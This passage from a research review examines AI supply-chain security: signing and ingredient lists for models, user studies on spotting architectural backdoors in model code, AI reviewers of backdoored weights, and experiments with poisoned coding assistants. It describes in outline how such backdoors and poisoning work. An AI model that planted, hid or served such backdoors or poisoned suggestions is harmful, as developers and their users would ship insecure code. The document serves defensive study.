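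At a meeting of 17 organisations described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), some participants said they could use only language models that their organisation had approved. Popular models were seen as less prone to vulnerabilities than newer ones from Hugging Face. Participants also mentioned paying for well-known models so that the provider would deal with vulnerabilities and licences, though others feared that the provider would train on their data. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that six months later, participants still found it hard to choose third-party models they could trust, and often relied on agreements with suppliers and on internal checks.

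*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies. Participants observed that public models can be vulnerable even with millions of downloads. One suggested vetting models the way some academic conferences check the software behind a paper. Participants also doubted whether the data scientists who build many AI systems had received any security training.

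### Signatures

A developer who trusts a well-known publisher still has to know that a file came from that publisher. At the meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), one participant called this an open problem. The group also wondered how anyone could tell whether a model presented on Hugging Face as a version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, was in fact Llama.

Digital signatures are the usual way to let people check who signed a model's files and whether anyone has changed them since. The publisher signs the files with a secret key, and anyone can then verify the signature. Like a hash, a signature does not show that a model is harmless.

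In 2022, few publishers on Hugging Face used the available tools for proving their identity. Jiang and colleagues examined 63,182 model repositories that August and found signed commits in only 132 (0.21%). Hugging Face also lets organisations prove that they control a web domain, but only 199 of 6,243 had done so. A developer who chose models by the publisher's reputation therefore usually had no proof of the publisher's identity.

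Signing has become easier since then. The Open Source Security Foundation has published a standard for signing models, and NVIDIA announced in July 2025 that it signs all the models it publishes in its catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). But a signature protects only people who check it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that enforcing these checks when a system downloads a model is still manual.

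The participants in 2024 also asked which of a model's files a publisher's hash should cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) argues that it must cover all of them. Publishers often sign only the weights or the packaged program, so attackers can alter templates and configuration files, and few releases on open hubs are signed as a whole.

User research on signing has so far focused more on ordinary software than on models. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports interviews with experienced practitioners about Sigstore, a signing tool that now also works with models. The interviews covered which risks had led teams to sign their software, what they had used before and where Sigstore caused difficulties. Similar interviews with model publishers could show whether they skip signing because it is awkward or because nobody who downloads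 their models asks for it.

### Ingredient lists

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. If someone discovers a flaw in one component, a company can search its lists to see which products use that component. An equivalent list for an AI system would also name the base model and the training data. The two main standards for software bills of materials added support for AI models in June 2023 and October 2024, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026).

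Many practitioners want the information that such a list would contain. The officials at the July 2025 meeting thought it would help to know what had gone into a public model, since someone might have poisoned it. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports interviews in which practitioners described current ways of tracing AI systems as ad hoc and insufficient. The researchers were developing one of the standards, so they had an interest in hearing this, but it is consistent with the 2026 survey of producers and consumers, in which fewer than a third of either group had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

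Practitioners are much less enthusiastic about producing the lists. When Ajibode and colleagues asked which proposed measures would meet resistance, 60% of producers and 34.7% of consumers named a requirement to use the AI version of SPDX, one of the two standards. Tools that generate the lists automatically were named by 32% of producers and 20% of consumers. One producer compared tracking every data source and library to counting "every grain of sand on a beach". A consumer objected that the tools invent or omit details because they cannot inspect a model's internals. Consumers were more favorable to a simpler rule requiring publishers to name the parent model and the data they had trained on.

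Experience with ordinary software suggests that adoption of ingredient lists for AI systems will be slow. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes slow adoption to limited awareness and immature tools, and cites a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with software ingredient lists. The officials reported in July 2025 that some software suppliers still refused to provide complete lists, and they feared that AI companies would do the same. They were also unsure what minimum details a list for an AI system should contain.

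Better tools would solve only part of the problem, because someone still has to record the information. Only 22% of producers in the 2026 survey said they fully documented more than 80% of their models, and the obstacle producers mentioned most often was lack of time. A compulsory list could make them record more, but a producer in a hurry might fill it in carelessly, and people who download the model would have little way to tell.

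## Can developers spot a backdoor in a model's code?

Developers can read the code that defines a model even when the model has no signature or full record of its origins. An architectural backdoor is in that code, so inspecting the weights will not reveal it. Two user studies tested how well people find such backdoors by reading the code, and participants in both missed most of them. Langford and colleagues released the first study as a preprint in February 2024 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with larger models in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. Both teams first asked participants which of two models they preferred, without mentioning backdoors. They then warned participants that the code might contain a backdoor and asked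 them to find it.

### What the reviewers had to find

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) described the first architectural backdoor, which reacted only to a checkerboard pattern, and not every time. Langford and colleagues then worked out how to make such backdoors react reliably to any pattern the attacker chooses. Each backdoor has a part that detects the trigger, a path that carries the signal through the network, and a part that changes the output.

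Testing a model does not help developers spot a backdoor in its code. Langford and colleagues built 12 types of architectural backdoor and trained each backdoored network and a clean copy from the same starting point. The learned weights were bit-for-bit identical because the trigger never appeared in the training data. The median backdoor slowed the model by about 5% and took nine lines of code.

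A nine-line backdoor is easy to overlook in a model definition because much of the harmless code there also looks strange. Developers often choose a design because it did well in tests, and cannot say why it works. Some architectures come from automated searches for fast and accurate designs, and their code is full of unexplained numbers.

Such backdoors may already be in circulation. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites threat reports from the security company Protect AI about examples "found in the wild" in two common model formats. Some of these files could be researchers' demonstrations, so the reports do not establish that anyone was harmed.

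### Choices made without a warning

All 11 participants in Langford and colleagues' study came from one university's computer science department. Five were undergraduates, one was a graduate and five were doctoral students in fields related to machine learning. Each compared five pairs of image-recognition models in PyCharm, a widely used code editor. They had one minute to look at each model, then picked one of the pair and briefly explained why. In 36 of the 55 choices, one of the two models contained a backdoor.

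| Model with a backdoor | Clean alternative | Chose the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet | 3 of 10 |
| ConvNeXt | RegNet | 2 of 5 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | 3 of 6 |
| GoogLeNet | VGG | 0 of 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | MNASNet | 0 of 7 |
| SwinTransformer | MaxViT | 4 of 5 |
| All pairs | | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Participants picked the backdoored model 33% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choice, but that figure mixes any effect of the backdoor with the appeal of the architecture. The study can't separate the two because the models in each pair had different architectures. People have strong opinions about architectures. When ten participants compared two clean models, ViT and MobileNetV3, all ten chose ViT.

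Participants said they had no real preference in 15 of the 55 choices. They attributed 11 choices to coding style, eight to familiarity with the architecture, six to simplicity and four to the smaller size of the network. The four people who chose the backdoored SwinTransformer all did so because it looked smaller or simpler than the clean alternative.

Participants based only five of their 55 choices on suspicion, and one of those five was still the backdoored model. All five came from pairs that contained a backdoor, so the planted code may have made a few people uneasy. The pattern could also be chance, since five choices picked at random would all come from those pairs about one time in nine. Langford and colleagues report that the few participants who noticed the planted code usually dismissed it as a part of the network they did not understand.

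Briglia and colleagues removed the main flaw in this comparison by giving participants a clean and a backdoored version of the same model. They did this for two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP, which process images and text together. The 14 participants were a master's student, ten doctoral students and three professionals, from two university departments and industry. Participants had 15 minutes to examine all four files and choose a version of each model.

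Eight of the 14 participants preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP. To explain their choices, they cited how a file imported other code, its coding style, how modular it seemed and the features it appeared to add, but none raised a security concern. The mention of added features suggests that some participants saw the planted code and took it for an improvement.

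These majorities make it unlikely that the planted code put many people off, which Langford and colleagues' pairs could not show. The majorities do not show that backdoors make code more attractive, because at least ten of the 14 participants would have chosen the same version about 18% of the time if they had tossed coins.

### What people found after a warning

In the second phase of the earlier study, Langford and colleagues told participants that the models might contain backdoors and described what a backdoor does. Participants then had two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious. Of their 55 reviews, 30 were of models with a backdoor.

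| Model | Reviews | Found the backdoor | Suspected harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| All six | 30 | 11 | 17 |
| Eight clean models | 25 | Nothing to find | 10 |

Participants found the backdoor in 11 of the 30 reviews of backdoored models, or 37%, the figure in the paper's abstract. Some other numbers in the 2024 preprint are inconsistent. The table's total row lists ten detections, but the percentage beside it is correct only for 11. The same row lists 19 reviews in which participants suspected harmless code, although the rows add up to 17. The text also says that participants identified backdoors in "10 out of 55 cases", or 18%, which understates the detection rate because it counts the 25 reviews of clean models as failures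 to find a backdoor.

Even the correct answers were often hesitant, and participants had little confidence in about half of them.

Detection rates also varied widely between the backdoors. Eight of the 11 detections were in ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2. In the other four models, participants found the backdoor in only three of 19 reviews (16%). The paper does not explain why these two backdoors were so much easier to find.

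The SwinTransformer backdoor relied on letters from other alphabets that look like an ordinary "x". PyCharm displayed these letters slightly differently and warned that the file contained unusual characters. Discouragingly, five of the six reviewers still missed the backdoor, so they either overlooked the warning or did not see why it mattered.

Briglia and colleagues' participants did much worse. The researchers described in general terms how such a backdoor would behave, then gave them five more minutes with the same four files. One of the 14 found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

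### Suspicion of harmless code

In Langford and colleagues' study, reviewers raised false suspicions about as often as they found backdoors. Reviewers of clean models suspected something harmless in ten of 25 reviews (40%), while reviewers of backdoored models found the backdoor in 37% of theirs. A team would therefore learn very little from an alarm raised by one of these reviewers.

The problem gets worse when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 contains a backdoor and reviewers perform as they did in the study. A team that checked 1,000 models would raise false alarms on about 400 clean ones and have a 37% chance of finding the backdoor. It would have to investigate roughly 1,100 false alarms for each backdoor it found, and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before it had investigated that many.

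Langford and colleagues report that 74% of identifications were mistaken. They appear to have used the printed totals, which give 29 false suspicions out of 39. The rows add up to 27 out of 38, or 71%, which makes no practical difference.

Among the harmless passages of code, participants most often suspected a standard one that downloads pre-trained weights from a link, followed by one that rescales images using fixed numbers. They also distrusted unfamiliar techniques, function arguments, and code that sets a network's initial weights. One participant disliked a common activation function enough to prefer a model without it.

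Some of these suspicions were sensible. Weights downloaded from a stranger's link could contain a separate backdoor, and Langford and colleagues note that attackers can also exploit image rescaling. Questioning the download link would be useful in a real review. It counts as a false suspicion here because the researchers had asked for the architectural backdoor, and a reviewer who settled on the link might stop looking.

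Briglia and colleagues report that several participants marked standard operations or unfamiliar blocks as suspicious, but they do not give a number. They could have counted these false alarms using their two clean files. Without a count, readers cannot tell whether their participants were more cautious than the earlier group or suspected just as much and were wrong more often.

### How precise the percentages are

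With samples this small, a common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a percentage is the Wilson method. For a share p of n observations, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 11 of 30, p is 0.367. The middle of the interval is then 0.382 and the margin on either side is 0.163, so the interval runs from 22% to 54%.

| Result | Share | 95% interval |
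|---|---|---|
| Backdoor found (Langford and colleagues) | 11 of 30 (37%) | 22% to 54% |
| Harmless code suspected in a clean model (Langford and colleagues) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 23% to 59% |
| Backdoored model preferred (Langford and colleagues) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 20% to 50% |
| Participant found at least one backdoor (Briglia and colleagues) | 1 of 14 (7%) | 1% to 31% |
| Backdoored Qwen3-VL preferred (Briglia and colleagues) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 33% to 79% |
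| Backdoored BLIP preferred (Briglia and colleagues) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 45% to 88% |

The intervals for the earlier study are too narrow, because the formula treats every review as if a different person had made it. In fact 11 people made all 30 reviews of backdoored models. A skilled reviewer probably succeeds on several models and a weak one fails on several, so a second review by the same person adds less information than a review by somebody new. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

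effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of reviews per person, about 2.7, and ρ measures how similar each person's results are to one another, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The paper reports results by model, not by person, so readers cannot calculate ρ. If ρ were 0.3, the 30 reviews would be equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 19–58%. If every participant either always succeeded or always failed (ρ = 1), the reviews would be equivalent to only 11, and the interval would be 15–65%.

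One in 14 avoids this problem because it is a proportion of people. Treating the two backdoors as separate attempts would give one in 28, or 4%, and suggest more evidence than there is.

The overall detection rate is also uncertain because Langford and colleagues used only six backdoors, and detection rates varied widely between them. If they had planted two more that were as easy to find as those in ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2, the overall rate might have been closer to 50%. Recruiting more participants would not solve this, since they would all be looking for the same six backdoors.

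Both teams acknowledge the limits of their results. Langford and colleagues call theirs "anecdotal evidence" and write that the study cannot support meaningful statistical inference. They chose to cover many architectures with few participants. They also collected the answers in conversation, so the interviewer's questions may have influenced them. Briglia and colleagues describe their results as qualitative evidence about how people review code, not a measurement of detection rates.

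These warnings apply fully to the percentages, although the earlier paper's abstract presents those figures as facts about machine-learning developers. The warnings are less of a problem for the claim that a quick read by one person is an unreliable defence. Even at the top of the widest interval for the earlier study, reviewers would miss about a third of the backdoors. At the top of Briglia and colleagues' interval, more than two thirds of participants would find none.

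The warning probably made participants more alert than usual, as priming does in programming experiments, but two minutes is far less than a serious security audit would take. Neither study shows what a specialist could find in a few hours.

### Why the second group found less

| | Langford and colleagues | Briglia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 undergraduates, 1 graduate, 5 doctoral students | 1 master's student, 10 doctoral students, 3 professionals |
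| Models | 16 image-recognition models, 6 with a backdoor | 2 vision-language models, each with and without a backdoor |
| Time before the warning | 1 minute per model | 15 minutes for four files |
| Time after the warning | 2 minutes per model | 5 minutes for four files |
| Backdoors found | 11 in 30 reviews | 1 in 28 reviews |

Inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Nearly half of the earlier group were undergraduates, whereas almost everyone in the later group was a doctoral student or a professional. However, neither paper reports how much security training participants had, which may matter more than their degree.

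Time is a more likely explanation. Once warned, the later group had 75 seconds per file, compared with two minutes in the earlier study. They spent longer with each file overall, but most of that time came before they knew what to look for. Briglia and colleagues added about 19 lines to Qwen3-VL, which they say is less than 1.5% of the implementation, so the file must have had over 1,200 lines. Reading all of it in 75 seconds would mean covering about 17 lines a second.

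The planted code was probably harder to recognise as well. Briglia and colleagues wrote it in the style of the surrounding file so it could pass for a legitimate component. Much of the gap between the studies also comes from the two easy backdoors in the earlier one. Without ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2, the comparison is three of 19 against one of 28, a difference that chance could easily produce. Excluding results after seeing them is a poor way to test a hypothesis, but doing so here shows how much the choice of backdoors can affect a detection rate.

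In some ways, the later task was easier than finding a backdoor in practice. Participants received only the files that might contain a backdoor and did not have to search a whole repository or its dependencies. They also had a clean version of each model to compare with the backdoored one. The file-comparison tool in many code editors would have shown every planted line within seconds, but Briglia and colleagues do not report whether anyone used one.

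For a developer who has a trusted copy of a model's code, comparing the downloaded version with it is a much better first step than reading from top to bottom. But the comparison only finds the changed lines, and someone still has to judge them. The participants who liked the apparent extra features may have found the right lines but misjudged them. Comparison also works less well when the downloaded version has many legitimate changes, as unofficial implementations often do.

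### Chatbots as reviewers

On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored files to two free chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. They asked each chatbot three questions about every file. One asked whether anything in the code was suspicious, another asked the chatbot to identify a backdoor, and the longest explained architectural backdoors and included an example. The researchers counted an answer as a hint if it didn't identify the backdoor but would have helped an expert find it.

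| Question | GPT-3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|
| Is anything suspicious? | 0 found, 2 hints | 3 found, 3 hints |
| Can you identify a backdoor? | 1 found | 3 found, 1 hint |
| Explanation and example | 0 found | 2 found, 2 hints |
| Total found | 1 of 18 (6%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

Bard scored 44% and the human participants 37%, but the interval for Bard's score, 25% to 66%, easily includes the human figure. GPT-3.5 did far worse than the participants. The claim in the paper's abstract that language models outperform humans at this task is therefore true of Bard at most. The longest question, which contained the most information, produced the fewest detections, and Bard twice refused to answer it.

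Both chatbots also flagged many harmless components. When asked whether anything was suspicious, GPT-3.5 flagged five to ten harmless components in every file, including six in a clean ResNet. Bard flagged up to five. A developer who had to check each of these would not have saved much time.

These results are now only of historical interest because both chatbots are long out of date. Current models would very probably do better, but the closest recent tests did not use models' source code. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* tests AI agents on compiled programs, which lack the names and comments that help a human reader. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, since overtaken by newer models, detected 49% of the backdoors and ranked second. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, detected 37%. The test also measures false alarms on clean programs.

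The scores on compiled programs are weak evidence of how well an AI reviewer would find architectural backdoors in model code. Python is easier to read than a compiled program, but a backdoor in an ordinary program eventually does something recognisable, such as accepting a secret password. An architectural backdoor only performs arithmetic, so the reviewer has to notice that the arithmetic has no good purpose.

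Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested an AI reviewer on the weights of small language models that somebody else had fine-tuned to write code. Some of these models had a backdoor that redirected web requests in the code to a different address. A script compared each model's weights before and after fine-tuning and summarised on one page which words the change affected most. The reviewer, a language model, then read the page along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

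The AI reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and only seven of 320 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would raise about 26 false alarms for each backdoor found, compared with roughly 1,100 for the human reviewers. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison between people and AI, but the figures show how much a low false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare.

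The result has several limits. Bulut could not show that the language model did better than a short script that applied fixed rules to the same page. The reviewer found none of the 48 backdoors in models that had received small added components instead of full fine-tuning. The study also excludes attacks on a model's architecture, and a method that looks for changed weights would miss a backdoor that doesn't change them.

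Earlier experiments by Bulut suggest that a backdoor can be much easier to spot when there is a clean version to compare with. Given one clean and one backdoored model, an AI system picked out the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only two of the 17 backdoored ones. Participants in Briglia and colleagues' study also had pairs and did badly, but the researchers had not told them that each pair contained one backdoor. The human study is worth repeating with that information and a tool for comparing files. A study could also let participants use an AI assistant, which neither paper reports doing.

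### Relying less on the reader

Langford and colleagues suggest ways to reduce how much code a reviewer must read. An architectural backdoor must detect its trigger in some form of the input that the attacker can interpret without knowing the learned weights. Usually only a few parts of a network handle such data, mainly near the input and the output, so a reviewer can concentrate on those. Diagrams of the network can also reveal an unexpected path. But some popular tools draw only the parts with learned parameters, so they leave out most architectural backdoors, and the diagrams of some large harmless networks look suspicious too. No user study has tested whether either technique improves detection.

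Software can do some of the checking without human judgement. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes backdoors that exploit the common practice of processing several inputs together, and proposes a deterministic automatic defence. A deterministic check gives the same answer every time, whereas answers from human reviewers and chatbots can vary.

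Briglia and colleagues built a detector that monitors a model while it runs. It learns from clean inputs how the model's internal activity normally changes from layer to layer, then flags inputs that produce an unusual pattern. It caught 92.4% of the inputs that activated the backdoor in BLIP and all 500 in Qwen3-VL, with false alarms on 9.9% and 2.6% of clean inputs, respectively. For Qwen3-VL, it also pointed to the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases, which gives investigators a place to start. However, it can react only after someone has used the trigger, and the researchers warn that an attacker who knew about the detector could design a less conspicuous backdoor.

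Langford and colleagues also tried a defence that does not require finding the backdoor. They added a small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer changes the input slightly, so the trigger no longer reaches the backdoor in the form the attacker planned. The backdoor remains in the model, but the attacker no longer knows what would activate it. In their tests, the added layers disrupted the backdoors with a minor loss in performance.

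## What developers do with a poisoned coding assistant

Many developers write code with the help of an assistant, a third-party model that never becomes part of their product. Coding assistants learn from large collections of public code, so an attacker who plants insecure examples there may be able to teach a model to suggest insecure code. An attacker can also publish a poisoned model on a model hub. In either case, the developer may be the last person who can keep the insecure code out of a product.

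In a study first released in December 2023, Oh and colleagues used a survey and a laboratory experiment to examine how well developers do this. Their participants were software developers and computer science students, who used models as tools and did not necessarily build them.

### Trust in two kinds of assistant

The survey covered completion tools, which suggest how to continue a line of code as the developer types, and generation tools, which write a whole passage of code from a description in English. Of the 238 respondents, 95.0% had used at least one of the two kinds. Most (89.5%) were students, although 83.2% of all respondents had been paid to program at some point.

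Respondents trusted completion tools much more than generation tools. About half (50.8%) trusted completion tools' suggestions often or always, and 8.4% rarely or never did. For generation tools, 12.2% trusted the suggestions often or always, and 36.6% rarely or never did. Respondents mostly judged the tools by whether the code worked, and only three gave security as a reason for distrust.

Oh and colleagues also checked whether respondents knew as much about security as they claimed. Most (81.5%) reported some security experience. But when the researchers showed them two short pieces of insecure code, 41.2% found the flaw in one, 18.5% found the flaw in the other, and only 8.4% found both. The correlation between claimed experience and score on this quiz was just 0.18. People who claimed experience trusted the assistants more, perhaps because they expected to catch any mistakes, but the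 quiz results suggest that many of them would miss some.

The researchers later emailed respondents to ask whether they knew about poisoning attacks on coding assistants, and 91.9% of those who replied did not. They do not report how many people replied. A follow-up question about how often people used the tools received 59 replies, but 91.9% does not correspond to a whole number of people out of 59. The smallest group that fits is 37, of whom 34 would have been unfamiliar with poisoning. The percentage for the full sample could therefore be noticeably different.

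### Three tasks and four flaws

For the laboratory experiment, Oh and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers from three software companies. The developers had an average of ten years' programming experience, and 12 worked mainly in cybersecurity. The researchers split them into three groups of ten, each with four security specialists. One group had a poisoned completion tool, another had a poisoned generation tool, and the third had no assistant.

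Both tools ran inside a popular code editor and used CodeGen, an openly available model that the researchers had fine-tuned on insecure examples. The triggers were programming terms that developers would naturally use in the tasks. Participants did not know that the study was about security or that the tools were poisoned.

They had three short programs to write in Python:

- **Encryption.** The program had to encrypt social security numbers before storing them. The poisoned tools suggested a fixed key, which anyone who sees the code can read, and a weak encryption mode known as ECB.
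- **Database search.** The program had to find the records of students in a given subject. The suggested code put the user's text directly into the database command, so a malicious user could change what the command did.
- **Domain lookup.** The program had to find the internet address that belongs to a domain name, using a command built into the operating system. The suggested code let a malicious user add further commands.

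The table shows how many programs had each flaw. The numbers in brackets are programs in which the flaw came from the poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | Poisoned completion | Poisoned generation | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure encryption key | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) | 1 of 9 |
| Unsafe database command | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) | 9 of 10 |
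| Unsafe system command | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) | 2 of 10 |

One developer without an assistant failed to complete the encryption task, which leaves nine in that group.

Security specialists did no better overall. Among developers who had a poisoned tool, none of the eight specialists used a secure key, compared with two of the 12 others. Some specialists sensed that the study concerned security, but most were unfamiliar with good cryptographic practice and said they had concentrated on getting the programs to work in the limited time. Years of programming experience made no measurable difference either.

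### How the suggestions got into the programs

Developers with the generation tool typically typed a brief request, skimmed the answer and ran the code. They submitted the code if its output was what the task required. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood the code they had submitted, yet all ten rated the domain lookup "very easy".

The completion group mostly started by searching the web. Several pasted in whole examples, which did not activate the tool. Others retyped examples and often ignored the tool's suggestions because they already knew what they wanted to write. They avoided many of the poisoned suggestions because of these habits, not because they had noticed anything wrong.

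Survey respondents said they trusted completion tools more, but developers in the laboratory accepted far more from the generation tool. The two samples were different, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to use developers' stated trust to predict what they will accept.

Fixing errors was particularly risky. One security specialist with the completion tool had already chosen a secure encryption mode when an unrelated error appeared. While trying to fix it, the specialist accepted the tool's weak mode, then accepted its fixed key to clear an error about key length. "I just used the code that the tool suggested," the specialist said afterwards. Another specialist, who had the generation tool, tried to create a random key but settled for the fixed one after running into errors and running short of time.

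Two participants using the generation tool rejected some of its suggestions for reasons mostly unrelated to security. One wrote the domain lookup without the tool because using it on an earlier task had stopped her from thinking of other solutions. The other doubted that the suggested code would work.

The developers without an assistant also owed much of their success to luck. Four of them found the same web page, which happened to show a secure way to encrypt data. Eight wrote a safe domain lookup because the Python function they used is safe by default, and they had not thought about the setting that would have made it unsafe. The one developer credited with a safe database search had made it safe by accident while removing errors. (The paper's text and its results table name different people.)

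### How strong the evidence is

*ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers with the generation tool were more likely to write insecure code. This conclusion needs an exception for the database task, where nine of ten programs were insecure with the tool and nine of ten without any assistant. One of the paper's conference slides limits the finding to the encryption and domain tasks, but a later slide omits that limit.

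On the domain task, the difference of seven against two looks large, but the groups are small. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce it. Nine of the 20 programs were insecure, and there are 167,960 ways to choose nine programs from 20. In 5,860 of these, at least seven of the nine belong to the generation group. In another 5,860, at least seven belong to the group without an assistant. The p-value is therefore

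(5,860 + 5,860) / 167,960 ≈ 0.07

This p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result also depends on the classification of a single program. One developer in the generation group kept the unsafe setting and added a filter that rejected only two special characters. Oh and colleagues counted this program as secure, although other characters could still have let an attacker add commands. If it counts as insecure, the comparison becomes eight against two and the p-value falls to 0.02.

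The evidence from the encryption task is stronger. The same test gives p-values of 0.011 for the key and 0.005 for the mode, and both results remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. None of the four differences between the completion-tool group and the group without an assistant is significant.

Oh and colleagues used chi-squared tests, which compare the observed counts with those expected if the groups did not differ, and reported p-values below 0.0005. They did not test the flaws separately. Their published test values match those obtained by pooling all the results, 118 from 30 people in one test and 80 from 20 people in the other. But a chi-squared test assumes that the results are independent, and several results from one person are not, as with the repeated code reviews.

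Counting people avoids this problem. Seven of the ten developers with the generation tool produced all four flaws, compared with one of the ten without an assistant, which gives a p-value of 0.02. So the difference between these two groups is probably real, but much less certain than the published p-values suggest.

Even so, the experiment cannot show that poisoning caused the difference, because no group used the same assistant without the poisoning. Ordinary assistants also suggest insecure code. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which 27.25% of suggestions were insecure, down from 36.54% in the original study. Without poisoning, CodeGen might still have suggested a fixed key or an unsafe database command to some participants.

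The experiment does show that developers often accept insecure suggestions. If they don't notice the flaw, it makes no difference to them whether an attacker planted it. The experiment would need a fourth group to measure how much poisoning adds to the mistakes an assistant would make anyway, which matters a great deal to an attacker.

### Studies of ordinary assistants

Experiments with unpoisoned assistants give some idea of what the missing group might have done. In the best-known experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 people were given five security-related programming tasks. Two thirds were undergraduates, 19% graduate students and 15% professionals. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, and 14 could not.

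The people with the assistant wrote insecure code more often on four of the five tasks and were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who gave the assistant clear instructions, or asked it only for small helper functions, tended to get more secure results. The comparison group had only 14 people, but the study found that an ordinary assistant can lower security while raising confidence. This makes the missing control group in Oh and colleagues' experiment a serious problem.

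Other studies have mostly found smaller effects or none. In a slightly earlier study, Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a C program, and those with an assistant made at most 10% more critical security mistakes. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023) compared 25 people's work with and without GitHub's assistant and found a benefit only on the harder of two tasks.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 159 participants, mostly freelance and company developers. The researchers asked them to build part of a website, with security in mind, using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Of the 159 programs, 138 worked, and the researchers scored the security of each working program from 0 to 5.

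| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average security score | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| Unsafe database command | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| No protection against forged requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Average scores did not differ statistically significantly (p = 0.077). The assistant seems to have helped with passwords, which have a well-known standard solution, but it made almost no difference to forged requests, in which another website uses a visitor's login to act on their behalf. Unlike Oh and colleagues, Jost and colleagues found that more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. Several participants said they used what they knew to check Gemini's answers.

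Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers do one task with Copilot and another without. Copilot helped them write working programs, but not significantly more secure ones. Although the researchers had told all the developers that security would be evaluated, only two mentioned it in their requests to Copilot. Many wrongly believed their finished code was secure.

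The 2026 results may look better because assistants have improved since Perry and colleagues' experiment, but differences between the studies could also explain it. The two 2026 studies recruited mainly working developers, while most of the earlier participants were students, and the tasks and programming languages also varied. The 2026 results still make it less likely that simply having an assistant explains all the insecure encryption in Oh and colleagues' generation group, though this evidence is indirect because the 2026 studies used newer assistants and different tasks.

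### Whether asking for security still works

Before coding assistants became common, developers rarely stored passwords securely unless someone asked them to. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the Bonn password experiments to see whether this was still true. Between February and June 2024, they randomly assigned 80 freelancers to one of four sets of instructions. All the freelancers were free to use an assistant, regardless of their instructions.

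| Instruction | Left passwords readable at first | Average security score at first (0–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 |
| Use an AI assistant | 17 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 |

(The paper's text gives seven for the last group, but its participant table and its total of 41 fit six.)

Asking for security made a large difference, and telling freelancers to use an assistant was no substitute for it. Among the freelancers who received both instructions, those who used an assistant scored significantly higher. This does not prove that the assistant helped, because the seven who did not use one had chosen to ignore an instruction. Six of them also left the passwords readable at first, so they may have followed the instructions less carefully.

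Yardim and colleagues also watched 21 students work on the task in a laboratory. Eleven stressed that people should check an assistant's answers, but only two checked every piece of code before using it. Two students, including one who had checked all the code, received good advice from ChatGPT but had trouble installing the library it recommended. They asked for a solution that did not need a library, and used the weaker method ChatGPT gave them. Nobody had poisoned their assistant, but like the specialist who gave up a secure encryption mode, they accepted less security to get past a technical problem.

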